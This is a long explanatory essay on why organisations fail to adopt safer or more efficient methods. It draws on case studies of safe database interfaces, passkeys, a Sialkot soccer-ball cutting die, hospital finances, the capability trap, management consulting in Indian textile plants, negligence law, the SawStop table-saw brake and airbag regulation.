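Tests of applications suggest that SQL injection is less common than its place on MITRE's list implies. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, draws on data for more than 2.8 million applications. It moves injection flaws of all kinds from third place to fifth and describes SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact. The two results are compatible because MITRE works from recorded flaws, which can multiply as researchers search more products, while OWASP measures the share of tested applications that have a given flaw.

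Frameworks probably explain much of the low frequency. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), an analysis by the security-testing company NVISO, notes that developers now write almost no applications entirely from scratch and often use a framework to store data. A developer who asks a framework for "all orders from this customer" may never write SQL, and the framework can use placeholders automatically. Most developers probably choose frameworks to save work and get the safer queries as a by-product.

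### Making the unsafe query impossible

For years, the usual way to prevent the remaining flaws was to train programmers and search their code for mistakes. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a 2024 article by the Google security engineer Christoph Kern, argues that neither works well enough, because a large program has hundreds or thousands of places where a programmer could make one. If a program has 1,000 queries and its programmers get each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are safe is 37%.

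Anderson and Moore also argue that a program's safety can depend on its most careless programmer, while testing benefits from everyone's combined effort. They conclude that software companies should employ more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. Google instead changed its tools so that a careless programmer could do less damage.

The careless step can be hard to spot. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes a function that adds whatever text it receives to a database command. A programmer working on another part of the system may pass it text that a visitor typed, without knowing that this text will become part of a command. A reviewer who looks at either piece of code alone might see nothing wrong.

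Google's database interface prevents SQL injection by accepting commands only as a special type, TrustedSqlString, instead of ordinary text. Programmers can make a TrustedSqlString only from trusted sources, such as text written in the program itself. They have to send anything a visitor types separately, as a parameter. If they try to join it to the command, the program does not compile.

Google also runs automatic checks that block the older, riskier interfaces. The error message can direct the programmer to the safe alternative, and anyone who needs an exception has to get approval from security experts. This is stricter than a safe default, which still lets programmers choose the unsafe option.

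Kern reports that the hundreds of Google applications using these interfaces have had no reported SQL injection vulnerabilities for more than a decade. Cross-site scripting is a related flaw in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. Around 2014, a large application such as Gmail typically had tens of these flaws a year. By 2025, hundreds of applications built on Google's safer frameworks together averaged less than one report a year.

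These are Google's own figures, and they count only reported flaws. Watson and colleagues also describe near-zero rates across more than 100 systems, but Kern co-wrote that report, so it may not be independent evidence. Still, the method leaves little room for accidental errors. A programmer could defeat it by rebuilding a visitor's text one character at a time from approved letters, but Kern considers this too obviously wrong for a well-meaning programmer to do. The method does not protect against malicious programmers.

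Kern also argues that development speeds up when programmers no longer have to think about these flaws. This is plausible but harder to check than the number of bug reports.

Google had unusually good reasons to make this investment. It runs many of the applications it writes, so it bears more of the losses from a breach than a company that only sells its software. It also does not have to convince a buyer that the code is safe. A small team can maintain the safe interfaces for thousands of developers. If such a team cost $2 million a year and served 400 applications, the annual cost would be $5,000 per application, while a firm with one application would have to pay the whole $2 million.

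Smaller firms can share the cost by using a public framework with the same protection built in. But maintaining a free framework also has an externality, because its maintainers receive little of the benefit.

Strict interfaces could also make security easier for buyers to judge. Buyers cannot count a product's undiscovered flaws, but they can ask whether the maker's tools reject unsafe database commands, and an auditor can check the answer.

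### How passkeys replace passwords

An attacker who breaks into a website's database may be looking for passwords. Websites normally scramble passwords before storing them, but attackers can still guess the weak ones and try them on other sites. Passkeys prevent this by removing the secret that the user and the website share.

When someone creates a passkey for a website, their phone or computer generates two linked cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, while the private key stays on the device or in an encrypted password manager. When the owner signs in, the website sends the device a random number, and the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The device then signs the number with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An attacker who steals the public key cannot use it to sign in.

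Passkeys also resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their password. The browser offers a passkey only to the website the owner created it for. A real bank's passkey will not work on a fake site with a slightly different address, even if the customer does not notice the difference. Passkeys do not protect an account if malicious software has taken over the device, or if an attacker steals the record that keeps someone signed in.

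Unlike parameterised queries, passkeys have a benefit that users can notice. Google, Microsoft and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, have all reported that sign-ins are faster and succeed more often with passkeys than with passwords. But all three promote passkeys, and their comparisons can overstate the benefit. People who set up passkeys may be more comfortable with computers, and they often sign in on a device they already use. Failed password attempts can also include strangers guessing passwords. A fairer test would offer passkeys to a random group of users and compare all sign-in attempts in that group with everyone else's.

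A website's owner could see even a small saving. If passkeys save ten seconds per sign-in, a person who signs in twice a day saves about two hours a year. An online shop can also count how many customers abandon a purchase because they have forgotten a password, and how many call for help. The shop therefore has a reason to adopt passkeys even if it ignores its customers' safety.

### Why passwords remain

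Account recovery has been one of the main obstacles to adopting passkeys. Earlier security keys often kept the private key on a single physical device, so a person who lost it and had no spare could lose access to the account. Copying passkeys between a person's devices through an Apple, Google or Microsoft account reduces that risk, but it also makes that account more important to protect. Passkeys have also been harder to move from one company's system to another's than passwords, which people can memorize.

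Websites therefore often keep the password as a fallback, which weakens the protection. An attacker can set up a fake website, claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable, and ask for the password instead. If the real website still accepts the password, the attacker gets in.

A user who adds a passkey but keeps the password gets most of the convenience immediately but only part of the safety. Adoption figures can hide this, because neither the share of accounts with a passkey nor the share of sign-ins that use one shows how many accounts have stopped accepting passwords.

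Apple, Google and Microsoft removed much of the work of starting to use passkeys. From 2022, they built support into their phones, computers and browsers, so most people did not have to buy or install anything. Google began offering passkeys by default on personal accounts in 2023, and Microsoft made new personal accounts passwordless by default in 2025. A website could then adopt passkeys without waiting for other websites to do so.

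Passkeys are easier to introduce than railway couplers because an organisation can benefit from them before others switch. Anderson and Moore found the same advantage in SSH and IPsec, two older technologies that protect connections between computers. Both spread because firms could benefit from using them internally.

Standard tools seem to be improving other sign-in methods too. OWASP kept authentication failures in seventh place on its 2025 Top 10 list, but thinks wider use of standard authentication frameworks is reducing how often they occur.

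### A benefit at every sign-in

Passkey users can notice an easier sign-in on the first day. Customers don't notice parameterised queries, and a shop that uses them may learn their value only when a competitor without them suffers a breach. If adoption depended only on visible benefits, passkeys would have spread easily and parameterised queries hardly at all.

OWASP's data suggest that most applications now avoid SQL injection, but passwords remain a common fallback. Part of the explanation is time, since developers had years to adopt parameterised queries before the major platforms supported passkeys. Another part is who has to change. A framework's designers can switch every new query to the safe form without asking customers to do anything. A website that removes passwords has to move each customer to a new way of signing in and still help those who lose their devices.

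Visible benefits may therefore be enough to get people to try a safer method, but not to give up the old one. In both cases, much of the remaining danger comes from the unsafe option that is still available. Google could remove that option from its database code because it controlled the code and could review the exceptions. A shop that stops accepting passwords risks losing customers who cannot sign in, but if it keeps accepting them, much of the harm falls on the customers whose accounts are stolen.

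## Pay and workload inside organisations

Owners and managers usually rely on other people to tell them whether a new method works, and then to use it. If the method would cut those people's pay or add to their workload, the organisation may reject it even though it would have raised profits. The adopter's condition does not account for this because it treats an organisation as one decision-maker with one set of accounts.

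An organisation may fail to adopt a safety improvement that also raises performance because of a conflict over pay, a shortage of time or a lack of knowledge. Outsiders tend to call all of these inertia, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

### A better way to cut pentagons

Factories in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan, make about 30 million soccer balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. Workers called cutters stamp them out of sheets of artificial leather, using a hydraulic press and a metal die that works like a cookie cutter. Cutters waste about 8% of the sheet on hexagons, which fit together without gaps, but they used to waste 20–24% on pentagons, which don't.

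*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a die that raised the yield from about 250 pentagons a sheet to at least 272. The researchers designed it after one of them noticed a different cutting pattern in a video of a Chinese factory. Because the die had nothing to do with safety, the firm itself would receive the benefit, which makes the case easier to interpret.

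A cheap promotional ball cost about $2.11 to make. The leather and its cloth backing made up a little under half the cost, and pentagons used a third of that material, so the new die saved about 1%, or 2 cents a ball. Even if pentagons took twice as long to cut and the owner paid for all the extra time, the median saving would still be 0.82%. Profit margins were about 8%, so profits would rise by roughly a tenth. The median firm would save $413 a month and recover its switching costs in 43 days.

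In May 2012 the researchers randomly divided 132 firms into three groups. They gave 35 firms the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration, gave 18 firms $300 in cash, and gave the other 79 nothing. The researchers expected the 35 firms to adopt the die so quickly that they planned to study how it spread to the rest. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

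One firm in the group that received nothing had also adopted the die. It was among the largest in Sialkot and had bought 32 dies. It paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus, whereas more than 90% of firms paid a pure piece rate, a fixed sum for each ball.

### What the die cost the cutters

In later tests, cutters averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Each sheet yielded more pentagons, but the number cut per minute still fell by about 15%. If pentagons take up a third of cutting time, a cutter on piece rates would earn about 5% less per hour. Cutters could not know in advance that the loss would be so small. If each pentagon had taken twice as long to cut as before, their hourly earnings would have fallen by 25%. This was a split incentive, because the owner would keep everything saved on leather while the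 cutters lost pay.

Owners could have fixed this cheaply. Cutters' wages were less than 0.5% of costs, so fully compensating them would have used only about 15% of the saving on leather, even if pentagons took twice as long to cut. One owner said he paid his cutter 100 rupees (about a dollar) extra a day and that it was "not a big deal", but most owners did not pay extra. When the researchers asked 18 owners why, six gave the most common answer, that workers would expect more such payments in future. Piece rates rarely changed for any reason. Ten of 24 firms kept their head cutter's rate the same for 13 months, despite annual inflation of 8.4%.

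Of 18 firms that had the die but were not using it, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. Some cutters also misled their employers. One told the researchers privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra pentagons from a sheet, then told the owner "only 2 to 4".

It may seem odd that an owner would believe someone with such an obvious interest in the answer. Atkin and colleagues explain it with a model in which a new tool can be one of three kinds:

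| New tool | Cutter on piece rates | Informed owner |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, saves no material | opposes it | opposes it |
| Slower, saves material | opposes it | wants it |
| Faster, saves no material | wants it | wants it |

The cutter's advice is useful in the first and last cases. If the owner thinks slower tools rarely save material, following it makes sense, even though this means rejecting the new die.

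An earlier tool fits the last row. In 1994, firms in Sialkot began using a die that cut two pentagons at once instead of one, which let cutters work faster. All 14 owners who could remember the timing said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance, though they were describing events from about twenty years earlier. Still, a general dislike of change cannot easily explain why the same trade, with the same pay system, resisted the later die after accepting this one.

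### A month's pay

In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the original 35 that were still making balls. They reminded every firm about the die and offered another demonstration. In 15 firms, chosen at random, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner, then offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner within a month that they could work with the new die. They included printers because the new layout required different printing screens.

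| | Bonus offered | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet using it | 13 | 13 |
| Of these, adopted within six months | 5 | 0 |

The cutter who had claimed two to four extra pentagons worked at one of the bonus firms. He cut 275 pentagons from a sheet while the owner watched, and the firm later adopted the die.

With so few firms, the result could be luck. If the same five firms would have adopted anyway, the chance that all five would be in the bonus group is about 2%, or 4% by the usual two-sided test. If one of the five had not adopted, the two-sided figure would have been about 10%. Atkin and colleagues used a more detailed test that compares the result with every possible way of dividing the firms. By that test, the result was significant at the 1% level in the first few months but only at the 10% level about a year after the offer,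 by which time one of the reminder-only firms had also adopted the die. A standard 95% interval for the increase in adoption runs from about 8 to 64 percentage points. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the offer increased adoption, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about why the offer worked. In a simulation, Atkin and colleagues found that if the money had only covered the cost of learning to use the die, it should have raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points, unless owners gave the die less than a 5% chance of working as promised. The estimated rise was 32 points. But the bonus firms also received an explanation of the pay conflict, free sheets for practice and a test in front of the owner, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from that of the money. Only eight of the 13 firms accepted the offer,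 and three of those did not adopt the die in the following months.

### Hospitals' margins on complications

Payment rules can put a whole hospital in the same position as the cutter, because its staff do the work of preventing complications while the insurer may keep the savings.

*Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (2013), a study led by Sunil Eappen, examined 34,256 operations at a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. Complications followed 5.3% of the operations. For each patient, the researchers calculated the contribution margin, which is the hospital's revenue minus the costs that vary with treatment.

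| Insurer | Share of patients | Margin without complications | Margin with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 40% | $16,936 | $55,953 |
| Medicare, mainly for people over 65 | 45% | $1,880 | $3,629 |
| All patients, including other groups | 100% | $7,642 | $15,726 |

Patients who paid for themselves and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, brought in a lower margin when they had complications, but together they made up only about a tenth of patients.

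The contribution margin leaves out fixed costs, such as buildings. With those included, the hospital made an average profit of $1,013 on each patient without complications and an average loss of $6,422 on each patient with them. Which measure a hospital should use depends on whether it has empty beds. A hospital with empty beds pays the fixed costs anyway, and a patient who stays longer brings in extra money. In a full hospital, that patient takes a bed that another patient could have used. Based on the averages for all patients, a full hospital loses money from a complication if the patient stays more than about twice as long as usual.

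Whether a surgical checklist seems affordable can depend on which margin the hospital measures. The hospital in the earlier example, with 4,000 operations and 120 complications a year, would spend about $57,000 on a checklist in the first year. If the checklist prevented 12 of those complications, the hospital would lose about $154,000 overall when measured by contribution margin, but gain about $33,000 when measured by total margin.

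These figures come from one hospital group, and patients with complications may have been sicker or had more expensive operations to begin with, so some of the extra margin might have arisen anyway. The study suggests that a finance director could look at accurate accounts and see no return from a prevention programme, but it does not show that any manager tolerated complications for the money.

In October 2014, Medicare began cutting inpatient payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on certain infections and other complications. A hospital that receives $50 million a year in these payments would lose $500,000. At the 2010 margins, that would cancel the extra income from about 290 complications among Medicare patients, but from only 13 among privately insured ones. The penalty also gives a hospital far from the cut-off little incentive to improve.

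In January 2026 Medicare went further for five kinds of surgery by making selected hospitals responsible for the cost of care until 30 days after the patient goes home. These hospitals can earn a bonus if spending stays below a target, and some must repay money if it goes above. This gives the hospital a share of the saving from a prevented complication. But both reforms apply to Medicare, and the widest gap in the 2013 study was for private insurance.

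### The capability trap

A change that would benefit everyone can also fail because nobody has time to make it. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) call one version of this the capability trap. They developed the idea from more than a dozen case studies of companies.

Output depends on how many hours people work and on how much they produce per hour, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. Machines wear out and procedures go out of date, so capability falls unless staff spend some of their time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects.

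Suppose a team spends 35 hours a week on production and 5 on improvement. It makes 10 units per production hour, or 350 a week. Each month, wear lowers hourly output by 0.5 units, and each weekly hour of improvement restores 0.1, so five hours a week are just enough to keep it steady. The manager then asks for 380 units a week. The team can deliver this immediately by moving three hours from improvement to production. It could instead move three hours from production to improvement and accept lower output at first.

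| Month after the change | Weekly output with 2 hours of improvement | Weekly output with 8 hours of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 320 |
| 2 | 369 | 330 |
| 3 | 357 | 339 |
| 4 | 346 | 349 |
| 5 | 334 | 358 |
| 6 | 323 | 368 |
| 7 | 312 | 378 |

Cutting the time spent on improvement gives higher weekly output for three months and higher total output for the first six. A manager whose superiors review the results after six months would therefore look better for cutting it, even though it was the wrong choice. If she responds to the falling output by cutting the last two hours of improvement time as well, output rises briefly and then falls even faster.

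Managers may also draw the wrong lesson from the early success. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each person and puts pressure on the staff. Each person finds two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the total and concludes that people had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the true figure. When the neglected process breaks down months later, this manager is likely to blame the workers again and increase the pressure.

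At one company, managers blamed the failure of a new product-development process on undisciplined engineers. The engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools. They met their deadlines by working around the process while appearing to follow it. This nominal adoption also occurs with some surgical checklists.

An oil refinery that BP owned in Lima, Ohio, improved both safety and performance by accepting higher maintenance costs at first. In 1994 it began training staff with a role-playing game in which players who invest in maintenance see costs rise before they fall. Maintenance costs at the real refinery then rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. Safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their former level, and the refinery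 put the gain at $43 million a year, for a cost of $320,000.

One team at Lima stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year and reduced pollution. The job took two weeks and cost $5,000, but team members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to the staff's belief that they had no time for improvements and could not make a difference. A real shortage of time can hardly explain it, since the job was so short.

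The results at Lima came from the refinery's own staff, and BP's 1996 announcement that it would close the site may have motivated people. A better comparison comes from Du Pont, the chemical company where the game originated. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7% at 23 similar plants that did not. The plants were not randomly assigned, so those that joined may have had more capable or more willing managers. *The Capability Trap*, a later paper, applies the theory to a fatal bridge collapse and to American health care, but finding the trap in a known failure is easier than predicting which organisations will fall into it.

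### Advice and help in Indian textile plants

Unlike the refinery team, which knew how to fix its problem, owners of weaving firms near Mumbai often did not see that they had one. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report an experiment that gave some of these firms free management consulting from 2008. The study covered 17 firms, averaging about 270 employees each, and 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories. At the start, 93% of the plants chosen for full help recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

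Consultants spent a month at every plant in the experiment, including the comparison plants, and left detailed recommendations. At the treatment plants they stayed another four months to help put the advice into practice. The share of the 38 practices in use rose by 38 percentage points at the treatment plants and by 12 at the plants that received only advice. Output at the treatment firms rose by 9.4% relative to the others. Productivity, which also counts savings on labour and materials, rose by 17%. Bloom and colleagues estimated the gain in profit at $325,000 a year per plant.

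The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. NBER's *Does Management Matter?*, a summary of the research, also says that firms failed to appreciate how the practices could improve performance. Many directors were sceptical even after the consultants arrived. The consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory, and the firm extended them once it saw results. Competition had not driven out the badly run firms, apparently because better-run rivals had too little managerial time to expand.

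A month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations achieved only about a third of the gain, so owners apparently needed more than to hear about the practices. The extra four months provided practical know-how, evidence from the owner's own factory, and several months of skilled labour. The labour would have helped owners who lacked time, so the experiment does not show that lack of information was the only obstacle.

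The researchers went back in 2017. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, report the share of the 38 practices in use at each stage:

| | Before | End of first study | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and four months' help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Advice only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The plants that had received full help had lost 40% of their gain, and the other plants had lost about two-thirds of theirs. Output per worker was still an estimated 35% higher at the firms that had received full help, although the follow-up had less detailed data than the original study. The practices had also spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms.

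Plants tended to drop practices when the plant manager left or the directors became busier. A new manager may not know why a practice matters, and directors who do know may be too busy to keep it up. Plants can therefore drop a practice even after their owners have seen it work there. Practices that many other firms also used were more likely to survive.

### Telling the three causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of adoption and a different remedy:

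| | Conflicting pay | Lack of time | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where adoption should already be higher | where the people doing the work share the gain | where staff have spare hours | where managers have seen the method work |
| What should raise it | a bonus or guaranteed earnings | protected hours or lower targets | a trustworthy demonstration |
| What should do little | more training alone | a demonstration alone | extra hours alone |

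Asking managers why they haven't adopted an improvement is unreliable, because one cause can look like another. The owner in Sialkot who thought the die yielded only two to four extra pentagons lacked knowledge because of how he paid his cutter. A manager in a capability trap may blame workers' motivation when their real problem is a lack of time. A hospital that declines to pay for a prevention programme may seem unaware of its benefits when it has worked out that the insurer would receive them.

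Experiments could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. A trial like the one in Sialkot could divide firms into four groups. In the first, an outsider would demonstrate the die to owners, with no bonus for their workers. The second group would receive a guarantee that cutters' earnings would not fall, the third would get paid time to practise, and the fourth would get only a reminder. If adoption were 10% with a reminder and 40% with an effective remedy, each group would need about 29 firms for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would therefore need about 116 firms, compared with 132 in the original study and 31 in the bonus experiment.

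## Liability and regulation: cars, table saws and software

Law can raise s, the share of the harm that an adopter bears, until a safer method pays for itself. But it can also protect firms that keep the old method or penalise the first firm to give it up.

Saw brakes and airbags help isolate this legal effect because they improve safety but not performance. A brake doesn't help a saw cut wood, and an airbag does nothing for a car until it crashes, so neither is a dominant improvement. Because B is zero or negative, a maker has little reason to fit either one without legal pressure or customers who will pay for safety.

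### How a lagging industry protects its members

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a court treats whatever most firms in an industry do as reasonable, and every firm resembles the adopter in the worked example. Each would gain 40 in performance from the change, spend 70 on switching and lost output, and prevent 200 in harm, a tenth of which it now bears.

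While most firms keep the old method, they are not negligent because they follow custom, and a firm that switches loses 10. Once most firms have switched, a firm that keeps the old method is negligent. If every victim sues and wins, that firm bears the full 200 instead of 20, so it would do better to switch.

Both situations are stable, as they were for the railways North and South. The two railways would have gained by switching together, but each of these firms would lose 10. The people these firms injure would gain 180 for every firm that switched.

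### The tugs without radios

By March 1928, some American courts had accepted custom as a defence. That month, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, around midnight in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its line off New Jersey.

The weather bureau broadcast a forecast every morning and evening. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Breakwater that afternoon, and at least three of their masters had received the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was for worse weather. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* both said they would have taken shelter if they had heard it, but their radios were personal sets, and neither worked.

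In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held that a tug owner could not excuse its lack of radios by pointing out that only one tug company supplied them to its crews. An industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", he wrote, and courts must have the final say on what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The owner did not bear the whole loss, because the barges its tugs were towing had leaked and their pumps had failed.

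The industry may have lagged less than the opinion suggests. Quimbee's case summary, *The T.J. Hooper*, reports trial testimony that about 90% of coastal tugs had radios. The testimony and the opinion can both be right if crews brought most of the sets themselves. Hand also noted that some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom to overrule. His statement about lagging industries therefore went further than the case required.

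Hand restated the test in 1947, in another case about a barge. Omitting a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In the worked example, the change costs 30 after subtracting the performance gain, and it prevents 200 in expected harm. A firm that refused it would be negligent even if other firms refused it too. If firms had to pay for the full 200 in harm, adopting the change would leave a firm 170 better off instead of 10 worse off, though in practice many victims never sue.

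### Doctors who set their own standard

Doctors kept the defence of following custom, which the tug owner was denied. According to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024), legal scholars agreed for most of the twentieth century that a doctor who followed customary practice had met the legal standard of care. Supporters of the rule doubted that jurors could judge medical methods, and trusted doctors to put patients ahead of money. In 2017 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a ruling that customary care need not be "scientifically tested or proven effective".

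Peters argues that the rule protects obsolete methods. University doctors have often told him that it is safer to "stay in the pack" with a discredited practice than to abandon it. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests.

The rule can also penalise a doctor who improves on custom. Suppose an old operation injures 10 in every 1,000 patients and a new one injures 5. If custom excuses the old operation, surgeons who perform it pay for none of the 10 injuries. A surgeon who performs the new one departs from custom and might have to pay for all 5. In *Torts and Innovation*, the legal scholars Parchomovsky and Stein argue more generally that courts' reliance on custom taxes innovators and subsidises firms that copy conventional technology.

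*Torts v. Technology* (2016) argues that American law is not hostile to innovation, partly because firms can avoid liability for a new technology's risks if nobody could have known about them. That protection would not help this surgeon, whose patients face a known risk.

Some evidence on how doctors respond comes from states that stopped judging them by local custom and began to judge them by national practice. Where care had been worse than average, the change raised the legal standard. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, compared this reform with caps on the damages that patients can win for pain and other non-financial harm. These are their estimates after allowing for other differences between states:

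| Measure | National standard, in states with worse than average results | Cap on damages, all states |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −9% | −4% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −22% | −1% |
| Injuries to mothers during childbirth | −29% | 0% |
| Preventable complications of childbirth | −42% | +4% |

The changes after damage caps are all small enough to be due to chance. A cap reduces the penalty for falling below a standard that most doctors already meet, because their own habits define it, whereas a higher standard gives them a reason to change those habits. In states that started with better results than average, care did not get worse when the national standard allowed it to.

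Frakes and Jena found no sign that these states were already catching up before the law changed, as poor performers often do without any help. The effect on patients is less certain. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes 2013), found that national standards closed 30–50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national average, with no associated change in patients' health. A national standard is still a custom, though a broader one, so neither study shows what would happen if courts abandoned custom altogether.

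By Peters's count, nearly half the states have formally dropped the custom standard, though custom still carries great weight in most of the country. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, approved a new standard that, according to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, lets juries override customary practice in some cases. Under that standard, a hospital could not defend skipping a surgical checklist merely by showing that other hospitals skip it too. The patient would still have to prove that the checklist would have prevented the injury.

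### The saw brake

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. Steve Gass invented a safety system for it called SawStop, which he was showing to manufacturers by 2000. In this system, the blade carries a small electrical signal. Skin conducts electricity, so a touch changes the signal and releases a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second, and the user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger. The user then has to replace the block and often the blade.

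The large manufacturers did not adopt it. They objected to the cost and the royalties, but according to Salon (2013), court records and testimony showed that they also feared liability for accidents with their conventional saws if a way to prevent severe injuries caught on.

The fear was reasonable. Suppose 100 people a year have serious accidents on a maker's conventional saws, and each could win $200,000 in a lawsuit. If putting the brake on one expensive model raises their chance of winning from 2% to 5%, the maker can expect to pay another $600,000 a year. If it sells 5,000 of the safer saws a year, that adds $120 to the cost of each one, on top of the cost of the brake.

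American evidence rules only partly protect a maker that improves its saws. If the improvement follows an accident, the maker can usually stop the victim from using it as proof that the old design was defective. But the rule does not cover accidents that happen after the improvement, so someone injured later on the maker's cheaper model could point to the safer one to show that a safer design was possible.

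David Peot, a retired official of the toolmaker Ryobi, described a slightly different fear at a trial in 2010. He testified that officials at meetings of the Power Tool Institute, the makers' trade body, had worried that if another manufacturer developed a safer saw, those without it would be at a disadvantage in liability cases (Levin, 2014). As with custom as a defence, each maker faced the least legal risk if nobody adopted the brake.

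SawStop accused table saw makers of agreeing to boycott its technology. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015), the Fourth Circuit let that claim proceed but dismissed a claim that the makers had manipulated safety standards. SawStop lost an appeal there in 2018 and never proved the boycott in court.

Not adopting the technology no longer protected the makers from liability once SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004. A year later Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179, according to the First Circuit. He had removed the blade guard, according to Abnormal Use's *First Circuit Upholds $1.5 Million Verdict Against Table Saw Manufacturer*. The jury still awarded him $1.5 million, and the First Circuit upheld the award in 2011. Salon counted about 150 lawsuits over the makers' decision not to use available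 safety technology.

By then, makers that had refused the brake were already facing the lawsuits they had feared. If liability had been the main obstacle, they should have become more interested in the brake, and some apparently did. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes Stanley Black & Decker's claim that Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi each asked for a licence in 2009. SawStop allegedly refused because it feared losing sales of its own saws. Fear of liability probably contributed to early resistance, but it cannot explain why brakes remained rare afterwards.

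### Patents, price and the withdrawn rule

Patents became a larger obstacle. Bosch developed a saw with its own system for pulling the blade out of reach, but in 2017 an American trade tribunal barred imports of the saw because it infringed SawStop's patents.

Cost mattered too, especially for portable saws. In Fine Woodworking's *SawStop inventor Steve Gass defends the latest table saw verdicts* (2011), the interviewer, Christiana, said nobody had proved that a portable saw could include the brake without roughly doubling in weight and price. SawStop partly answered this in 2015 with a portable model, but it cost about $1,300. A contractor saves money immediately by buying a cheaper saw, but workers like Osorio bear the risk of injury.

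The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on a table saw rule in 2011 and proposed one in 2017. It would have required saws to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approached the blade at one metre a second. CPSC (2023) repeated an earlier staff estimate that the rule would prevent or lessen 54,800 injuries a year. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports the National Consumers League's estimate that all blade injuries, including 4,000 amputations, cost society more than $4 billion a year. That is about $73,000 per injury.

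CPSC withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It would have to issue a new one if it decided to act. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* criticises rules that impose unnecessary costs or reduce competition without reasonably advancing safety. In a later summary of its work, CPSC argued that the saw rule would have given one patent holder a monopoly in practice.

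The monopoly was a real concern. Feldman and Dziak (2024) noted in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that SawStop had offered to give up one of its more than 100 patents, and only after the rule took effect. It had also sued Felder, whose technology the agency's staff had identified as a potential competitor. A binding promise to license every necessary patent on fair terms would have dealt with much of this objection. Without one, the rule could have let SawStop charge its rivals as much as they could afford for its patents.

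### Airbags

The American government tried for more than twenty years to get airbags into cars. In 1970 the Department of Transportation first required "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. It later set August 1975 as the deadline for putting them in the front seats of all new cars. For the two years before that, carmakers could instead install seat belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

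Most makers chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring interlocks and gave itself the power to veto future rules that required anything other than belts. This also made it harder to require airbags, even though they didn't interfere with ordinary trips as interlocks did.

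General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped. One transport secretary suspended the passive-restraint requirement in 1976, and the next restored it in 1977, with deadlines from 1982 to 1984. The 1977 rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around people when they close the door.

The department had expected airbags in about 60% of new cars, but by 1981 the makers planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, mostly a type that people could unhook and leave unhooked. The cars would have met the rule without protecting many more people, which is close to nominal adoption. The department, by then under another secretary, cancelled the requirement because it doubted that such belts would do much good.

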